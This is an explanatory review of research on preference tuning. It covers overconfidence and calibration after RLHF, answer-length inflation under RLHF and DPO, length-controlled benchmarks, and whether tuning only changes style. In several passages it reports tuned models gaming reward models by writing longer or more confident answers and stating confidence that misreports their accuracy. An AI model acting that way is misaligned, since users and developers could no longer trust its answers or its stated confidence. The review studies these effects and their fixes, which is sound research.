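The last three rows are the clearest causal evidence against preference tuning on this point, because those runs used the same prompts and differed only in the reward. If Llama was overconfident at every confidence level, its average stated confidence equals its accuracy plus its ECE, which gives 94 per cent after SFT and over 99 per cent after RLHF with confidence prompts. After RLHF, it rated its confidence in nearly every answer 10 out of 10, so its AUROC fell almost to chance.

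Ordinary RLHF raised average confidence only to about 95 per cent. Accuracy rose by more, so the ECE fell slightly. Including the tests in which Llama reasoned before answering, ordinary RLHF lowered the ECE in 9 of 12 comparisons, which contradicts Leng and colleagues' summary that it made calibration worse. The summary fits Mistral better. Its ECE rose in five of the six tests without reasoning, though the increases were tiny, at most 0.017.

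The corrections reduced overconfidence without harming general ability. On MT-Bench, a test of conversation, Llama scored 8.00 after ordinary RLHF and 8.05 and 7.87 with the two corrections. But the AUROC was hardly better than the SFT model's, so in these tests the corrections mostly lowered the model's stated confidence in right and wrong answers alike, which would still leave users with little idea which answers to doubt.

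The DPO version of the first correction worked better. Training a DPO-tuned Mistral 7B further on answers with high and low scores reduced its average ECE from 0.395 to 0.264 and raised its AUROC from 0.55 to 0.61. Training on the same answers without the scores reduced the ECE to 0.325, so about half of the reduction in ECE came from the extra preference data alone.

All these models had 7 or 8 billion parameters, and Leng and colleagues don't report repeated runs with different seeds. The mechanism may also matter less in practice than in the experiment, because few ordinary prompts ask for a confidence score out of ten. A reward model might also rate confident wording more highly, but Leng and colleagues did not test this.

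### Answers in the assistant's turn

Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues found another source of overconfidence in the chat format. They showed each tuned model a question and an answer and asked how likely the answer was to be correct. The answer appeared either in the assistant's turn, as if the model had written it, or in the user's message.

On average, the models' stated confidence in the same answer was 18 percentage points higher when it appeared in their own turn, and 27 points higher when they gave their confidence as a phrase instead of a percentage. With percentages, the gap ranged from 1.5 points in Llama 3.1 70B to 35 points in Qwen3 30B. For GPT-5.2, the only commercial model tested, the gap was 11 points with percentages and 22 with phrases. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues call this an "ownership bias" and suggest that models trust their own answers because they assume they had good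 reason to give them.

The researchers inserted all four options in turn, so the models hadn't chosen most of these answers. The extra confidence must therefore come from where the text appeared in the chat, and perhaps from the wording of the question, which used "your answer" in one version and "the answer" in the other.

Moving the answer to the user's turn lowered the average ECE for percentages from 0.61 to about 0.43, close to the base models' 0.39. Removing the template had lowered it only to 0.55. Changing the format can therefore hide or reveal much of the difference between base and tuned models without changing the weights. But the models must have learned to treat the two turns differently in post-training, and the experiment can't show whether they learned this from SFT or from preference tuning.

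Anyone can use this trick by pasting a model's answer into a new message and asking how likely it is to be right. It may not help much in deciding which answers to trust, because confidence in right and wrong answers overlapped heavily in both versions. Because three of every four options were wrong, lowering confidence in everything would also improve the expected calibration error (ECE). However, the gap persisted on tests without a list of options, including school arithmetic, where it averaged 10 points.

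### The same answer under different prompts

The finding that stated confidence is better calibrated than token probability also depends on the context in which researchers measure the token probability. In *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, Kim and Kang (2026) asked five tuned models of 7 to 9 billion parameters for a guess and the probability that it was correct. They kept each answer, its stated confidence and whether it was marked correct fixed, and measured the answer's token probability in different contexts, including after the bare question and after the full prompt that had produced it.

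The average token probability was 0.15 after the bare question and 0.73 after the full prompt. This is probably because a chat model tends to answer a bare question with a full sentence, so it gives a low probability to the reply "Paris" alone, even if its full sentence would almost certainly name Paris. Adding only an instruction to answer as briefly as possible produced most of the increase.

The ranking of the two signals also changed. Stated confidence had an average AUROC of 0.70, which was better than token probability after the bare question (0.57) but worse than token probability after the full prompt (0.76). The better signal clearly switched in 8 of the 20 combinations of model and dataset that Kim and Kang tested. It also switched in 8 when they used ECE instead of AUROC. Four larger models, with up to 72 billion parameters, showed shifts at least as large.

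Tian and colleagues estimated probabilities by sampling, so this doesn't directly overturn their result. But it means that neither signal is better in general, and that studies comparing them need to report their full prompts. Multiple-choice tests are less vulnerable. When the models answered with a letter, the shift was small in four of the five, and the ranking by AUROC never changed. So the charts of GPT-4's calibration before and after post-training are less likely to be an artefact of this kind.

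Kim and Kang also found a possible partial explanation for the ownership bias by having models rate answers without telling them who had written them. On questions a model had got wrong, it gave its own wrong answer 4.4 points more confidence than another model's wrong answer. A model may therefore favour an answer because it rates the answer as plausible, even when it isn't told who wrote it. Wording had a larger effect. On trivia questions, models gave the standard form of a correct answer 11.4 points more confidence than an accepted alternative, but gave a correct answer only 5.6 points more than a plausible wrong one.

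### Signals that survive tuning

The token probabilities of tuned models still carry information about which answers are right, so overconfident statements may come from a failure to report that information.

Miao and Ungar (2026), in *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models*, looked for information about a model's accuracy in its activations, the numbers it computes as it processes text. They fitted a linear formula, called a probe, that predicts from the activations how often the model will answer a given question correctly. In the base version of Qwen2.5 7B, the probe's predictions had a correlation of 0.80 with the model's actual accuracy. A second probe predicted the confidence the model would state. The two probes relied on almost unrelated directions in the activations, so the model could represent its chance of being right and still state a quite different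 confidence.

They then calculated the difference between a base model's activations when it stated high and low confidence, and added this difference to the tuned version's activations or subtracted it from them. This changed the stated confidence of all three models they tried. For Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, it could move the average from its normal 88 per cent to anywhere between 11 and 96 per cent.

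This is good evidence that the mechanism for stating confidence survives post-training. It is weaker evidence that the accuracy signal does, because the probe results that Miao and Ungar describe in detail come from a base model. They also used the accuracy probe to decide how far to adjust confidence on each question. This reduced the ECE on competition mathematics from 0.35 to 0.03 in the base version of Mistral 7B, but the probe had been trained on questions with known answers.

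### Rewards for honest confidence

If overconfidence comes from what the reward favours, a different reward should be able to prevent it. *Beyond Binary Rewards*, a 2025 paper from MIT, replaces the usual reward for a correct answer with one that also depends on stated confidence. *Beyond Binary Rewards* (2025) defines it as

R = c − ( q − c )²

where

- c is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong;
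- q is the model's stated confidence, between 0 and 1.

If an answer has a probability p of being right, its average reward works out as

p² − ( q − p )²

The second term is zero when the model states its true chance of being right, so accurate confidence earns the highest reward. The first term is larger for answers that are more likely to be right, so the reward still favours finding the best answer. If that answer has a 60 per cent chance of being right, stating 60 per cent earns 0.36 on average, and stating 100 per cent earns 0.20. The usual reward would average 0.60 whatever confidence the model stated.

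Leng and colleagues' second correction lacks this property. Its bonus rises linearly with stated confidence, so a model gets the most reward by stating full confidence when its expected reward is above average and zero confidence otherwise. This may be one reason the model's confidence scores fell without becoming more informative.

Models trained with the MIT reward became both more accurate and better calibrated. *RL-ARC* (2026) builds on the same idea by also using the confidence a model expresses during its reasoning. But *Calibrating LLMs with Semantic-level Reward* (Yu, Niu and colleagues, 2026) found that a Llama model trained with the MIT reward could still state different confidence levels for answers that meant the same thing.

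Yu and colleagues therefore rewarded calibration without asking for a score. Their method samples eight answers to a question and rewards right answers for agreeing with the others and wrong ones for disagreeing. The model's confidence is then calculated from how much its answers agree. The table shows average ECEs on four sets of factual questions:

| Model | Before training | Reward for correctness alone | Reward for correctness and calibration |
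|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | 0.173 | 0.186 | 0.108 |
| Qwen | 0.259 | 0.258 | 0.111 |
| Mistral | 0.201 | 0.206 | 0.130 |

Reinforcement learning thus improved calibration when the reward took it into account, and changed it little when the reward ignored it.

These methods need questions with known answers, which most preference data lacks. A developer tuning a model on essays or personal advice would need something closer to Leng and colleagues' corrections, which treat the answer people prefer as correct. That would teach the model to express confidence when people are likely to prefer its answer, even though that answer may be wrong.

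## The claim that RLHF makes models long-winded

People who complain that chatbots ramble often blame RLHF, saying that raters mistake length for quality. They assume that answers get longer during preference tuning, that raters' preference for length causes this, and that the extra words are a fault.

RLHF and DPO both usually make a model's answers longer. The main cause is preference data in which the longer answer wins slightly more often. Training can turn this slight preference into a strong bias. Preference tuning on other data leaves length unchanged or even reduces it. It is harder to tell whether the added length is a fault, because a longer answer may contain more useful information, and the judges who compare models often prefer longer answers too.

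### How much answers grow

Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *A Long Way to Go*, trained SFT versions of LLaMA 7B on three sets of preference data. WebGPT consists of general questions with answers that people compared. Stack consists of technical questions from Stack Exchange, where the answer with more upvotes counts as the better one. RLCD consists of conversations in which a language model wrote both replies, one of them after a prompt that encouraged a bad reply. These are the average answer lengths in tokens:

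| Data | SFT | DPO | RLHF |
|---|---|---|---|
| WebGPT | 100 | 164 | 230 |
| Stack | 203 | 248 | 257 |
| RLCD | 59 | 68 | 94 |

The starting point was always the SFT model, so the preference stage caused the growth in length. The true growth was probably larger on WebGPT and Stack, because the researchers cut answers off at about 256 tokens.

*Disentangling Length from Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* (Park, Ermon and colleagues, 2024) found that answers grew more under DPO. Pythia 2.8B models tuned on Anthropic's preference data and on Reddit summaries gave answers about twice as long as those in the training data. On Anthropic's data, answers were almost twice as long as the SFT model's within the first tenth of a pass through the data. A lower β produced longer answers.

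How much RLHF lengthens answers depends on what the raters judge. When Singhal and colleagues trained a reward model only on judgements of harmlessness, it tended to give longer answers lower scores, and RLHF with this reward model did not lengthen answers. This makes sense because a short refusal is usually harmless.

### The share of the reward that came from length

A longer answer could earn more reward because it is better or because the reward model gives higher scores to longer answers regardless of quality. To separate these effects, Singhal and colleagues grouped answers by length into 20-token bins and measured how much the reward had risen within each bin.

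Suppose short answers get a reward of 1 and long answers get a reward of 2, both before and after RLHF. If the SFT model writes mostly short answers and the RLHF model writes mostly long ones, the average reward rises only because the answers are longer.

Only 2 per cent of the reward gain on WebGPT occurred within bins of similar length, compared with 27 per cent on RLCD and 53 per cent on Stack. The WebGPT figure is unreliable because few SFT answers were as long as the RLHF model's. A second run with three times the KL penalty kept the lengths closer together, and the shares were then 15 per cent on WebGPT, 19 per cent on RLCD and 57 per cent on Stack. Length therefore accounted for most of the gain on WebGPT and RLCD in both runs. On Stack, the SFT answers were already close to the length cut-off, so the model had less to gain by writing more.

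These percentages describe the reward model's scores, not the quality of the answers. If the longer answers also contained more useful information, the method would still attribute the gain to length.

### Length as the only reward

Singhal and colleagues then replaced the reward model with a formula that ignores what the answer says:

1 − | n / L − 1 |

where

- n is the number of tokens in the answer;
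- L is a target length, set to 156 for WebGPT, 250 for Stack and 120 for RLCD.

An answer of the target length earns 1, and an answer half as long earns 0.5. The researchers used a panel of simulated annotators, built on OpenAI models, to compare the results with ordinary SFT answers. The table shows how often the panel preferred each alternative:

| Alternative to an ordinary SFT answer | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
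|---|---|---|---|
| RLHF with a reward model | 58% | 58% | 63% |
| RLHF with the length formula | 56% | 59% | 64% |
| Length formula without a KL penalty | 53% | 58% | 51% |
| Longest of eight SFT answers | 48% | 57% | 52% |

The length formula did about as well as the reward models, which had learned from tens of thousands of comparisons. The last row is evidence against the explanation that the simulated annotators simply liked long answers. On WebGPT and RLCD, the longest of eight SFT answers was longer on average than the answers from models trained with the length formula, yet the annotators did not clearly prefer it to an ordinary SFT answer.

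Training for length must therefore have changed the answers in some other way. Singhal and colleagues suggest that the KL penalty discourages repetition and padding, so the model has to reach the target length by being more descriptive. If so, the experiment supports the claim that the reward models had learned little beyond length more strongly than the claim that the longer answers were no better.

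### How a slight preference becomes a strong one

Most preference datasets favour longer answers only slightly. The last row of this table comes from *Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis* (2026), and the others from Singhal and colleagues:

| Data | Pairs in which the longer answer is preferred |
|---|---|
| WebGPT | 55.7% |
| Stack | 59.6% |
| RLCD | 63.1% |
| Preference data for OLMo 2 1B | 55.3% |

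The length gap can be much larger when models of different sizes write the two answers. Ettinger and colleagues examined Olmo 3's preference pairs before filtering. The preferred answer was at least 564 tokens longer in a fifth of the pairs that matched a 32B model's answer with a 0.6B model's, and at least 538 tokens longer in a fifth of the pairs judged by GPT models.

Preference tuning can make answers much longer even when the preferred answers in the training data are only slightly longer than the rejected ones. In Park and colleagues' conversation data, preferred answers averaged 79.6 tokens and rejected ones 75.7. In their summarization data, preferred summaries averaged 37.9 tokens and rejected ones 35.2. A model that only copied the preferred answers would hardly become more long-winded.

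In RLHF, the reward model can exaggerate the preference for longer answers. Singhal and colleagues tracked how confidently their reward models ranked each training pair. In most pairs, the models scored the two answers about equally. When they were confident, they usually scored the longer answer higher, even when people had preferred the shorter one. Among answers to the same prompt, the correlation between length and reward was between 0.55 and 0.72.

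DPO uses the change in an answer's probability from the starting model as an implicit reward. Park and colleagues found that this reward had little or no correlation with length on the training answers, but that length accounted for 30 to 46 per cent of its variation on answers written by the tuned model. They conclude that DPO, like RLHF, goes wrong when the model produces answers unlike those in its training data. The second result partly restates the problem, though, because a model that has become wordier will tend to give long answers more probability than its starting model did.

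The DPO formula may add to the problem because it uses the change in an answer's log-probability, which is a sum over the answer's tokens. If training makes every token 1 per cent more probable, the change is about 0.5 for a 50-token answer and 2 for a 200-token answer. Training can therefore widen the gap between preferred and rejected answers more easily when the preferred one is long. *Length Desensitization in Direct Preference Optimization* (2024) reduces the influence of length on this sum. Doing so for the preferred answers alone shortened Llama 3 8B's answers on AlpacaEval to 352 tokens, from 393 with ordinary DPO.

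### What people and model judges prefer

Language models often replace human raters, and some favor longer text more strongly than people do. In *Verbosity Bias in Preference Labeling by Large Language Models*, Saito, Wataoka and colleagues (2023) asked GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 to judge pairs of conversations that people had already compared. People tended to prefer the longer conversation. The models usually agreed with them when they did, but much less often when they had preferred the shorter one. The difference in agreement was 33 percentage points for GPT-4 and 43 for GPT-3.5.

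These figures may overstate the models' bias, because the dataset has only one human judgement per pair. If longer answers usually are better, human mistakes will be more common among the pairs where someone chose the shorter answer, and a careful judge would disagree with those mistaken choices.

DPO can also shorten answers when the judge prefers brevity. Qian (2026), in *Grounding Language Models in Speech Does Not Fix "AI Flavor"*, tried to make a 0.6B model's Chinese essays sound less artificial. GLM-5.3-Flash, which judged the pairs, chose the shorter essay in 68 per cent of the pairs used. DPO on 240 pairs cut the median length from 237 characters to 75, although the prompts asked for about 300. The model was tiny, and the only task was writing short essays.

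### The length set by supervised fine-tuning

SFT sets a model's typical answer length before preference tuning changes it. *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues, 2024) lists two models on its leaderboard that were trained with SFT but no preference tuning. A 12B Pythia model averaged 726 characters per answer, and Guanaco 13B averaged 1,774. The June 2023 version of GPT-4, which had been through RLHF, averaged 1,140. So a model without preference tuning can write longer answers than a model with it, although these models differ in much more than their SFT data.

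Olmo 3 provides better evidence that SFT data can reset the length of a model's answers. Its Instruct branch starts from Think's SFT checkpoint, but Ettinger and colleagues report that after further SFT its answers were short and contained no trace of Think's written reasoning. The average length was almost the same as when the Think stage was skipped.

### Balancing the data and penalising length

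If pairs that favour length cause the growth, balancing them should reduce it. Singhal and colleagues tested this by removing pairs until longer and shorter answers won equally often at every size of length gap. They trained new reward models on the remaining pairs and repeated RLHF:

| | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model's accuracy, original data | 61.5% | 70% | 80% |
| Reward model's accuracy, balanced data | 52.6% | 61.9% | 73.1% |
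| Correlation of reward with length, original | 0.72 | 0.55 | 0.67 |
| Correlation of reward with length, balanced | −0.13 | −0.09 | 0.62 |
| Answer length after RLHF, original | 230 | 257 | 94 |
| Answer length after RLHF, balanced | no result | 148 | 82 |
| Balanced model's win rate against the original | no result | 57% | 44% |

On Stack, balancing the pairs made answers shorter than the SFT model's 203 tokens, and the simulated annotators preferred them to the standard RLHF model's. This is the clearest evidence that the pairs caused the extra length and that it was unnecessary.

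The other datasets show the limits of balancing. On WebGPT, the reward model's accuracy fell almost to chance, so it had probably learned little besides length. On RLCD, the correlation with length barely changed, perhaps because other features of the preferred answers are correlated with length. Qian found that balancing lengths across the dataset also did not help with essays that were becoming too short. Even when the two texts in each pair differed by no more than 30 characters, DPO reduced the median length to 121 characters, because the conversational style the judge preferred tends to be brief.

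Singhal and colleagues also tried changing the reinforcement learning instead of the data. They raised the KL penalty, rescaled the rewards, penalised long answers or left them out of training. Answers usually grew less with these changes, but they stayed longer than the SFT model's, and the reward was always lower than with standard RLHF. Two of the methods often prevented the model from learning. The best compromise was rescaling the rewards on WebGPT, where answers averaged 128 tokens instead of 230 and won 49 per cent of comparisons with standard RLHF.

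For DPO, Park and colleagues added length directly to the loss:

−log σ( d + α · ( n₁ − n₂ ) )

where

- d is β times the gap between the preferred and rejected answers' shifts in log-probability;
- n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of tokens in the preferred and rejected answers;
- α is the price of each token;
- σ is the logistic function, which turns a score into a probability.

If α is 0.01 and the preferred answer is 100 tokens longer, the formula gives that answer a 73 per cent chance of winning on length alone, before the model has changed. The first update is therefore about half as strong as in ordinary DPO. If the preferred answer is instead 100 tokens shorter, the first update is about 1.5 times as strong as in ordinary DPO.

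At the same β, the penalty made answers much shorter without significantly changing GPT-4's ratings. Park and colleagues also compared penalised models at a low β with ordinary models at a high β whose answers had the same average length. The penalised models' win rates were higher by almost 20 per cent on conversations and 15 per cent on summaries. The penalty was not the only difference, because the lower β also constrained these models less as they learned from the preferences, but the penalty kept their answers from getting longer as a result.

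### Estimating a win rate at equal length

Evaluation can hide the problem, because a wordier model will score higher on a benchmark whose judge favours long answers. AlpacaEval compares a model's answers to 805 instructions with those of a fixed baseline, and a version of GPT-4 chooses the winner. When Dubois and colleagues prompted the baseline model itself, GPT-4 Turbo, to answer in as much detail as possible, its win rate against its ordinary answers rose from 50 to 64.3 per cent. Prompting it to be concise lowered the win rate to 22.9 per cent.

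Their length-controlled version first fits a formula to the judge's decisions:

P(win) = σ( θ + φ · tanh( Δ / s ) + ψ · γ )

where

- θ is the model's general advantage over the baseline;
- Δ is the model's answer length minus the baseline's, and s is the standard deviation of that difference;
- φ is the effect of length on the judge's decisions about this model;
- γ is the difficulty of the instruction, and ψ is how much that difficulty affects this model compared with the baseline;
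- tanh levels off at large values, so a huge length advantage counts for little more than a big one.

The length-controlled win rate is the average of σ( θ + ψ · γ ) over all instructions, which is the formula's prediction if both answers were equally long. Suppose that, on one instruction, length adds 0.6 to a model's score and everything else adds up to −0.5. The formula gives the model a 52 per cent chance of winning with the length term and 38 per cent without it.

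Adjusting for length reversed some rankings. In March 2024, a DPO-tuned Mistral model from Snorkel that chose the best of 16 answers had a win rate of 34.9 per cent, with answers averaging 2,616 characters. The June 2023 version of GPT-4 had a win rate of 15.8 per cent, with answers averaging 1,140 characters. With length controlled, Snorkel's model had 30.0 per cent and GPT-4 had 30.2, which moved GPT-4 up 20 places. In general, open models that had been through preference tuning lost the most.

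The adjustment raised the ranking's correlation with Chatbot Arena, where users vote on pairs of answers, from 0.94 to 0.98. This suggests that GPT-4's judgments favored longer answers more than people's did, as Saito and colleagues had found. Arena voters may also favor longer answers, though, so the adjusted scores may still have some length bias.

Controlling for length also affects how well a fix for wordiness seems to work. *Eliminating Biased Length Reliance of Direct Preference Optimization via Down-Sampled KL Divergence* (2024) compares two ways of tuning Tülu 2 13B. Answers averaged 400 tokens with an iterative form of DPO and 250 with Park and colleagues' length penalty. The penalised model was 4.7 points behind on the ordinary win rate but only 0.8 points behind on the length-controlled one.

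A more direct method is to compare each answer with a reference answer of similar length. *Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations* (2024) used both methods to measure how much DPO had improved Tülu 2. The gain in win rate fell from 4.7 to 3.2 points for the 7B model, from 6.5 to 5.1 for the 13B model and from 8.3 to 7.0 for the 70B model. Length inflated the benefit of DPO, but at least two thirds of the gain remained.

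### Style control on Chatbot Arena

Chatbot Arena also calculates its scores by fitting a formula to the results of pairwise comparisons. In 2024 its operators added measures of style to the formula (LMSYS, *Does style matter?*, 2024). For each vote, they recorded how much the two answers differed in length and in the number of headings, lists and bold passages. They divided each difference by the two answers' total, so that 20 extra tokens count for more when the answers have 20 and 40 tokens than when they have 500 and 520. The fitted formula gives every model a score with the effects of style removed.

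Length had by far the largest effect on votes, with a coefficient of 0.249, compared with 0.031 for lists, 0.024 for headings and 0.019 for bold text. But formatting alone could still change a model's rank considerably:

| Model | Original rank | Controlling for length | Controlling for formatting | Controlling for both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 6 | 5 | 4 | 4 |
| GPT-4o mini | 6 | 8 | 11 | 11 |
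| Grok-2 mini | 6 | 15 | 15 | 18 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 16 | 14 | 8 | 10 |

Part of the effect in the formatting column may come from length, since longer answers tend to have more headings and lists.

LMSYS warned that style control can't separate length from quality when the two go together. An explanation that makes an answer clearer also makes it longer, so style control may subtract some of the credit the answer deserves. LMArena's *Does Sentiment Matter Too?* later extended the method to emoji and emotional tone. Arena-Hard v2, an automatic benchmark, now also has built-in length control, as *Quality Determines Direction, Length Shapes Magnitude* (2026) describes.

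### Whether the extra length is a fault

Controlling for length doesn't show whether users were wrong to prefer the longer answers. Ferrara, Rumi and Bonchi (2026), in *BA-DPO*, prove that preference votes alone can't show this either. They model each vote as depending on an answer's quality plus the rater's personal bias towards a feature such as length. The votes show how raters' biases differ, but if all raters favour length by the same amount, the votes look exactly as they would if longer answers were better.

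A developer therefore has to decide how long answers should be. By default, BA-DPO keeps the starting model's preference for length and treats the raters' shared taste for long answers as bias. Ferrara and colleagues tested this on MultiPref, a set of 30,847 judgements by 227 people. Ordinary DPO on these judgements made answers longer. BA-DPO removed about half of the increase without lowering judged quality, so much of the added length was apparently unnecessary.

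Some of the added length is useful. When Becker and colleagues compared Olmo 3's checkpoints on questions about varied entities, DPO increased the number of both correct and unsupported claims. A reader who wants a full account might welcome the extra facts, but someone who asked only for a date would have to search the answer for it. Length is most clearly a fault when it can be cut without loss, as on Stack, where the judges preferred the shorter answers.

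### Newer reward models and overcorrection

Developers now often try to remove length bias from reward models, and some have overcorrected. *One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) tested five reward models on school arithmetic. For each question, Llama 3.1 8B wrote a wrong answer (184 words on average), a correct answer (171 words) and a longer rewrite of the correct answer (477 words). The reward models had to choose between the wrong answer and one of the correct versions.

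An older model based on DeBERTa usually chose the correct answer when it was long but did no better than chance when it was shorter. Several newer models had the opposite bias, choosing the wrong answer more often when the correct one was long. Fein and colleagues attribute this to training data curated to remove the preference for length. Marking down a padded answer is reasonable when a shorter one is just as good, but these models sometimes chose a short answer that was wrong. The test covers only arithmetic and artificially lengthened answers, so it doesn't show that newer models penalize long answers in general.

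In the same experiment, Fein and colleagues tested a fix that needs no retraining. They calculated the average difference between a reward model's activations on long and short correct answers, then removed that component before the model scored an answer. This reduced the bias in both directions without lowering accuracy on the shorter answers.

Removing one bias from the reward may also push training towards another. In *Reward Bias Substitution*, Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) trained Llama 3.2 3B Instruct by RLHF with one of the newer reward models from that test. They compared no length penalty with two strengths of penalty, using four random seeds for each setting. Without a penalty, the model's stated confidence and accuracy stayed at their original levels. With a penalty, its answers became shorter, but it also became more confident and gave fewer correct answers on TriviaQA,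 a test of factual recall. Its accuracy on the multiple-choice benchmark MMLU did not change.

Only the strength of the penalty differed, so the comparison isolates its effect well. Lamparth and colleagues explain that when a model can no longer earn reward by writing more, training pushes it toward another feature that the reward model scores highly, such as the confident wording that reward models rewarded in earlier experiments. A simpler explanation is that shorter answers leave less room for doubts and qualifications. In either case, a developer who checked only length and MMLU would have missed the damage.

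They also reviewed 30 published methods for reducing bias in preference tuning and found that none came with enough evidence to rule out replacing one bias with another. Most evaluations use a fixed set of answers, but the new bias may appear only in answers the model writes after training. They recommend using the corrected reward to train the model or select answers, then checking those answers for changes in length, confidence and flattery as well as accuracy.

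### Long reasoning traces

Reasoning models often write thousands of tokens before they answer. This length comes mainly from RLVR, not from preference tuning. *Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs* (Li, Lou and colleagues, 2026) explains that a model trained with RLVR writes more because extra reasoning slightly raises its chance of reaching the correct answer.

Shortening a model's reasoning can make it less accurate. In one set of tests, a model distilled from DeepSeek R1 scored 41.0 per cent on the AIME 2024 mathematics competition after standard reinforcement learning, using an average of 12,885 tokens per problem. Training with a limit of about 4,000 tokens lowered the score to 32.5 per cent. On the easier MATH500 problems, the same limit lowered the score only from 87.2 to 86.5 per cent.

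Much of the reasoning was still unnecessary. Li and colleagues divided each reward by a number that grows with the answer's length relative to other attempts at the same problem. A wrong answer still gets no reward however short it is, so the model can't gain by giving up early. This raised the AIME score to 44.0 per cent with 8,760 tokens per problem, and the MATH500 score to 88.7 per cent with less than half the original number of tokens. The same method also limited how much longer ordinary answers became when they trained Qwen3 8B with a reward model.

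## The claim that tuning only teaches style

Many researchers believe that a language model acquires nearly all its knowledge in pretraining, and that later training only changes how it presents that knowledge. In the popular version of the claim, RLHF only makes a model more polite and more likely to use lists.

The claim holds up well for tone, format and refusals, which a model can learn from very little data, but badly for reasoning, which keeps improving after the style has settled. Most of the best-known evidence on either side comes from supervised fine-tuning or from whole post-training pipelines, so it can't show what preference tuning does by itself.

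### A chatbot from 1,000 examples

Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023) named this idea the superficial alignment hypothesis in *LIMA*. They proposed that a model acquires almost all its knowledge and abilities in pretraining, and that later training teaches it which of the formats it has seen to use with people. If so, a small set of good examples should be enough to turn a base model into an assistant.

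They tested this with SFT on LLaMA 65B, a base model from Meta, using exactly 1,000 prompts with answers. Most came from popular posts on websites such as Stack Exchange and wikiHow, and the researchers wrote 200 themselves. The prompts covered many subjects, but the answers all resembled those of a helpful assistant. Crowd workers then compared the resulting model, LIMA, with other assistants on 300 new prompts:

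| Compared with | LIMA's answer preferred or tied |
|---|---|
| text-davinci-003 | 65% |
| Bard | 58% |
| Claude | 46% |
| GPT-4 | 43% |

LIMA's figures include ties, so people preferred GPT-4's answer to LIMA's 57 per cent of the time and text-davinci-003's 35 per cent. LIMA also tended to beat a LLaMA 65B model trained on Alpaca's 52,000 machine-written examples. Both models had the same base, so this is good evidence that training on a few carefully chosen examples can work better than training on many ordinary ones.

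A smaller experiment also supports the hypothesis. LIMA's training data contained no conversations, and in live chats the model failed on 15 of 42 turns. When Zhou and colleagues added 30 conversations to the data, it failed on only 1 of 46. Thirty examples could hardly have taught the model to converse from scratch, so it probably already had most of what it needed.

But LIMA used no preference data. People often cite its win over text-davinci-003, which OpenAI had trained with RLHF, as evidence that RLHF adds little. The two models had different base models from different companies, and either difference could explain the result. To measure what preference tuning adds, Zhou and colleagues would have had to train LIMA further on preference pairs and compare it with the original. Their experiment shows that a developer can make a decent chatbot without preference tuning, but not what preference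 tuning does to a model.

### Comparing predictions token by token

Lin, Ravichander and colleagues (2023), in *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs*, looked for more direct evidence. They had a tuned model answer a question, always choosing its most probable token. At each position, they gave the base model the same question and the tuned model's answer up to that point. They then checked where the tuned model's next token ranked among the base model's predictions. They called the position "unshifted" if the token ranked first, "marginal" if it ranked second or third, and "shifted" if it ranked lower.

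"The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs" compared Llama 2 7B with its chat version on 1,000 prompts. On average, the chat model's token was also the base model's top choice at 77.7 per cent of positions (unshifted), its second or third choice at 14.5 per cent (marginal), and ranked lower at 7.8 per cent (shifted). The shifted tokens were mostly words that organise an answer or make it polite or cautious, such as "However", "Thank" and "sorry". Words that carried facts were mostly unshifted. The two models disagreed most in the first few tokens and less as the answer went on.

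This is good evidence that the facts in a tuned model's answers usually come from pretraining. The base model could give the right answer by itself after the opening "Thank you for asking! The", but the method supplies that opening, which the base model would not have written. In a 200-token answer with these shares, the base model's first choice would differ from the tuned model's at about 45 positions, and any one of those differences could change the rest of its answer.

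Counting tokens also gives a polite phrase the same weight as a digit that determines whether a sum is right. *Extracting and Understanding the Superficial Knowledge in Alignment* (Chen, Perin and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which a tuned model correctly adds up a bakery bill to $694. At the first digit of the total, the base model would have written 8 instead of 6. That is one changed token among many, but it makes the answer wrong by $200.

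Lin and colleagues found similarly few shifted tokens in two other pairs of models. The tuned models in those pairs had only SFT, while Llama 2's chat version had both SFT and RLHF, so none of the three comparisons isolates the effect of preference tuning.

### Prompting a base model to act as an assistant

If tuning mostly changes style, a prompt that demonstrates the style should do much the same job. Lin and colleagues wrote one called URIAL, which contains general instructions and three example questions with well-organised, friendly answers. They tested it on 1,000 prompts. GPT-4 marked ordinary answers from 1 to 5 for helpfulness, clarity, accuracy, depth and engagement, and ChatGPT marked the answers to harmful requests for safety. These are the average marks:

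| Model | Base, no examples | Base, URIAL prompt | Tuned version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 2.90 | 4.33 | 4.47 (SFT and RLHF) |
| Llama 2 70B | 3.33 | 4.74 | 4.67 (SFT and RLHF) |
| Mistral 7B | not reported | 4.63 | 4.44 (SFT) |

With three examples and no tuning, the larger Llama model slightly outscored a version tuned with RLHF. But the scores included clarity and engagement, which depend largely on presentation, and the examples show the model how to present an answer. Lin and colleagues also say that developers may still need tuning for programming, mathematics and models that act as agents.

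The result held up only partly in later tests. Zhao, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2024), in *Is In-Context Learning Sufficient for Instruction Following in LLMs?*, tried URIAL on nine base models with MT-Bench, in which each question has a follow-up and GPT-4 marks both answers out of 10. The tuned version had the higher average in all nine cases. These are five of them:

| Model | First answer: URIAL | First answer: tuned | Follow-up: URIAL | Follow-up: tuned |
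|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 70B | 7.61 | 7.37 | 6.61 | 7.03 |
| Mistral 7B v0.1 | 7.49 | 7.31 | 5.86 | 6.39 |
| Llama 3 8B | 6.84 | 8.29 | 4.65 | 7.42 |
| Llama 3 70B | 7.71 | 8.96 | 5.09 | 8.51 |
| GPT-4 | 7.96 | 8.96 | 5.04 | 9.03 |

URIAL scored higher than the tuned version on first answers only with Llama 2 70B and Mistral 7B v0.1, both of which Lin and colleagues had used in their tests. On follow-up questions it always scored lower, usually by a wide margin. Part of the gap arises because URIAL's examples contain no follow-ups. When Zhao and colleagues added follow-ups to the examples, Llama 3.1 8B's follow-up score rose from 5.31 to 6.44, still below the tuned version's 7.73.

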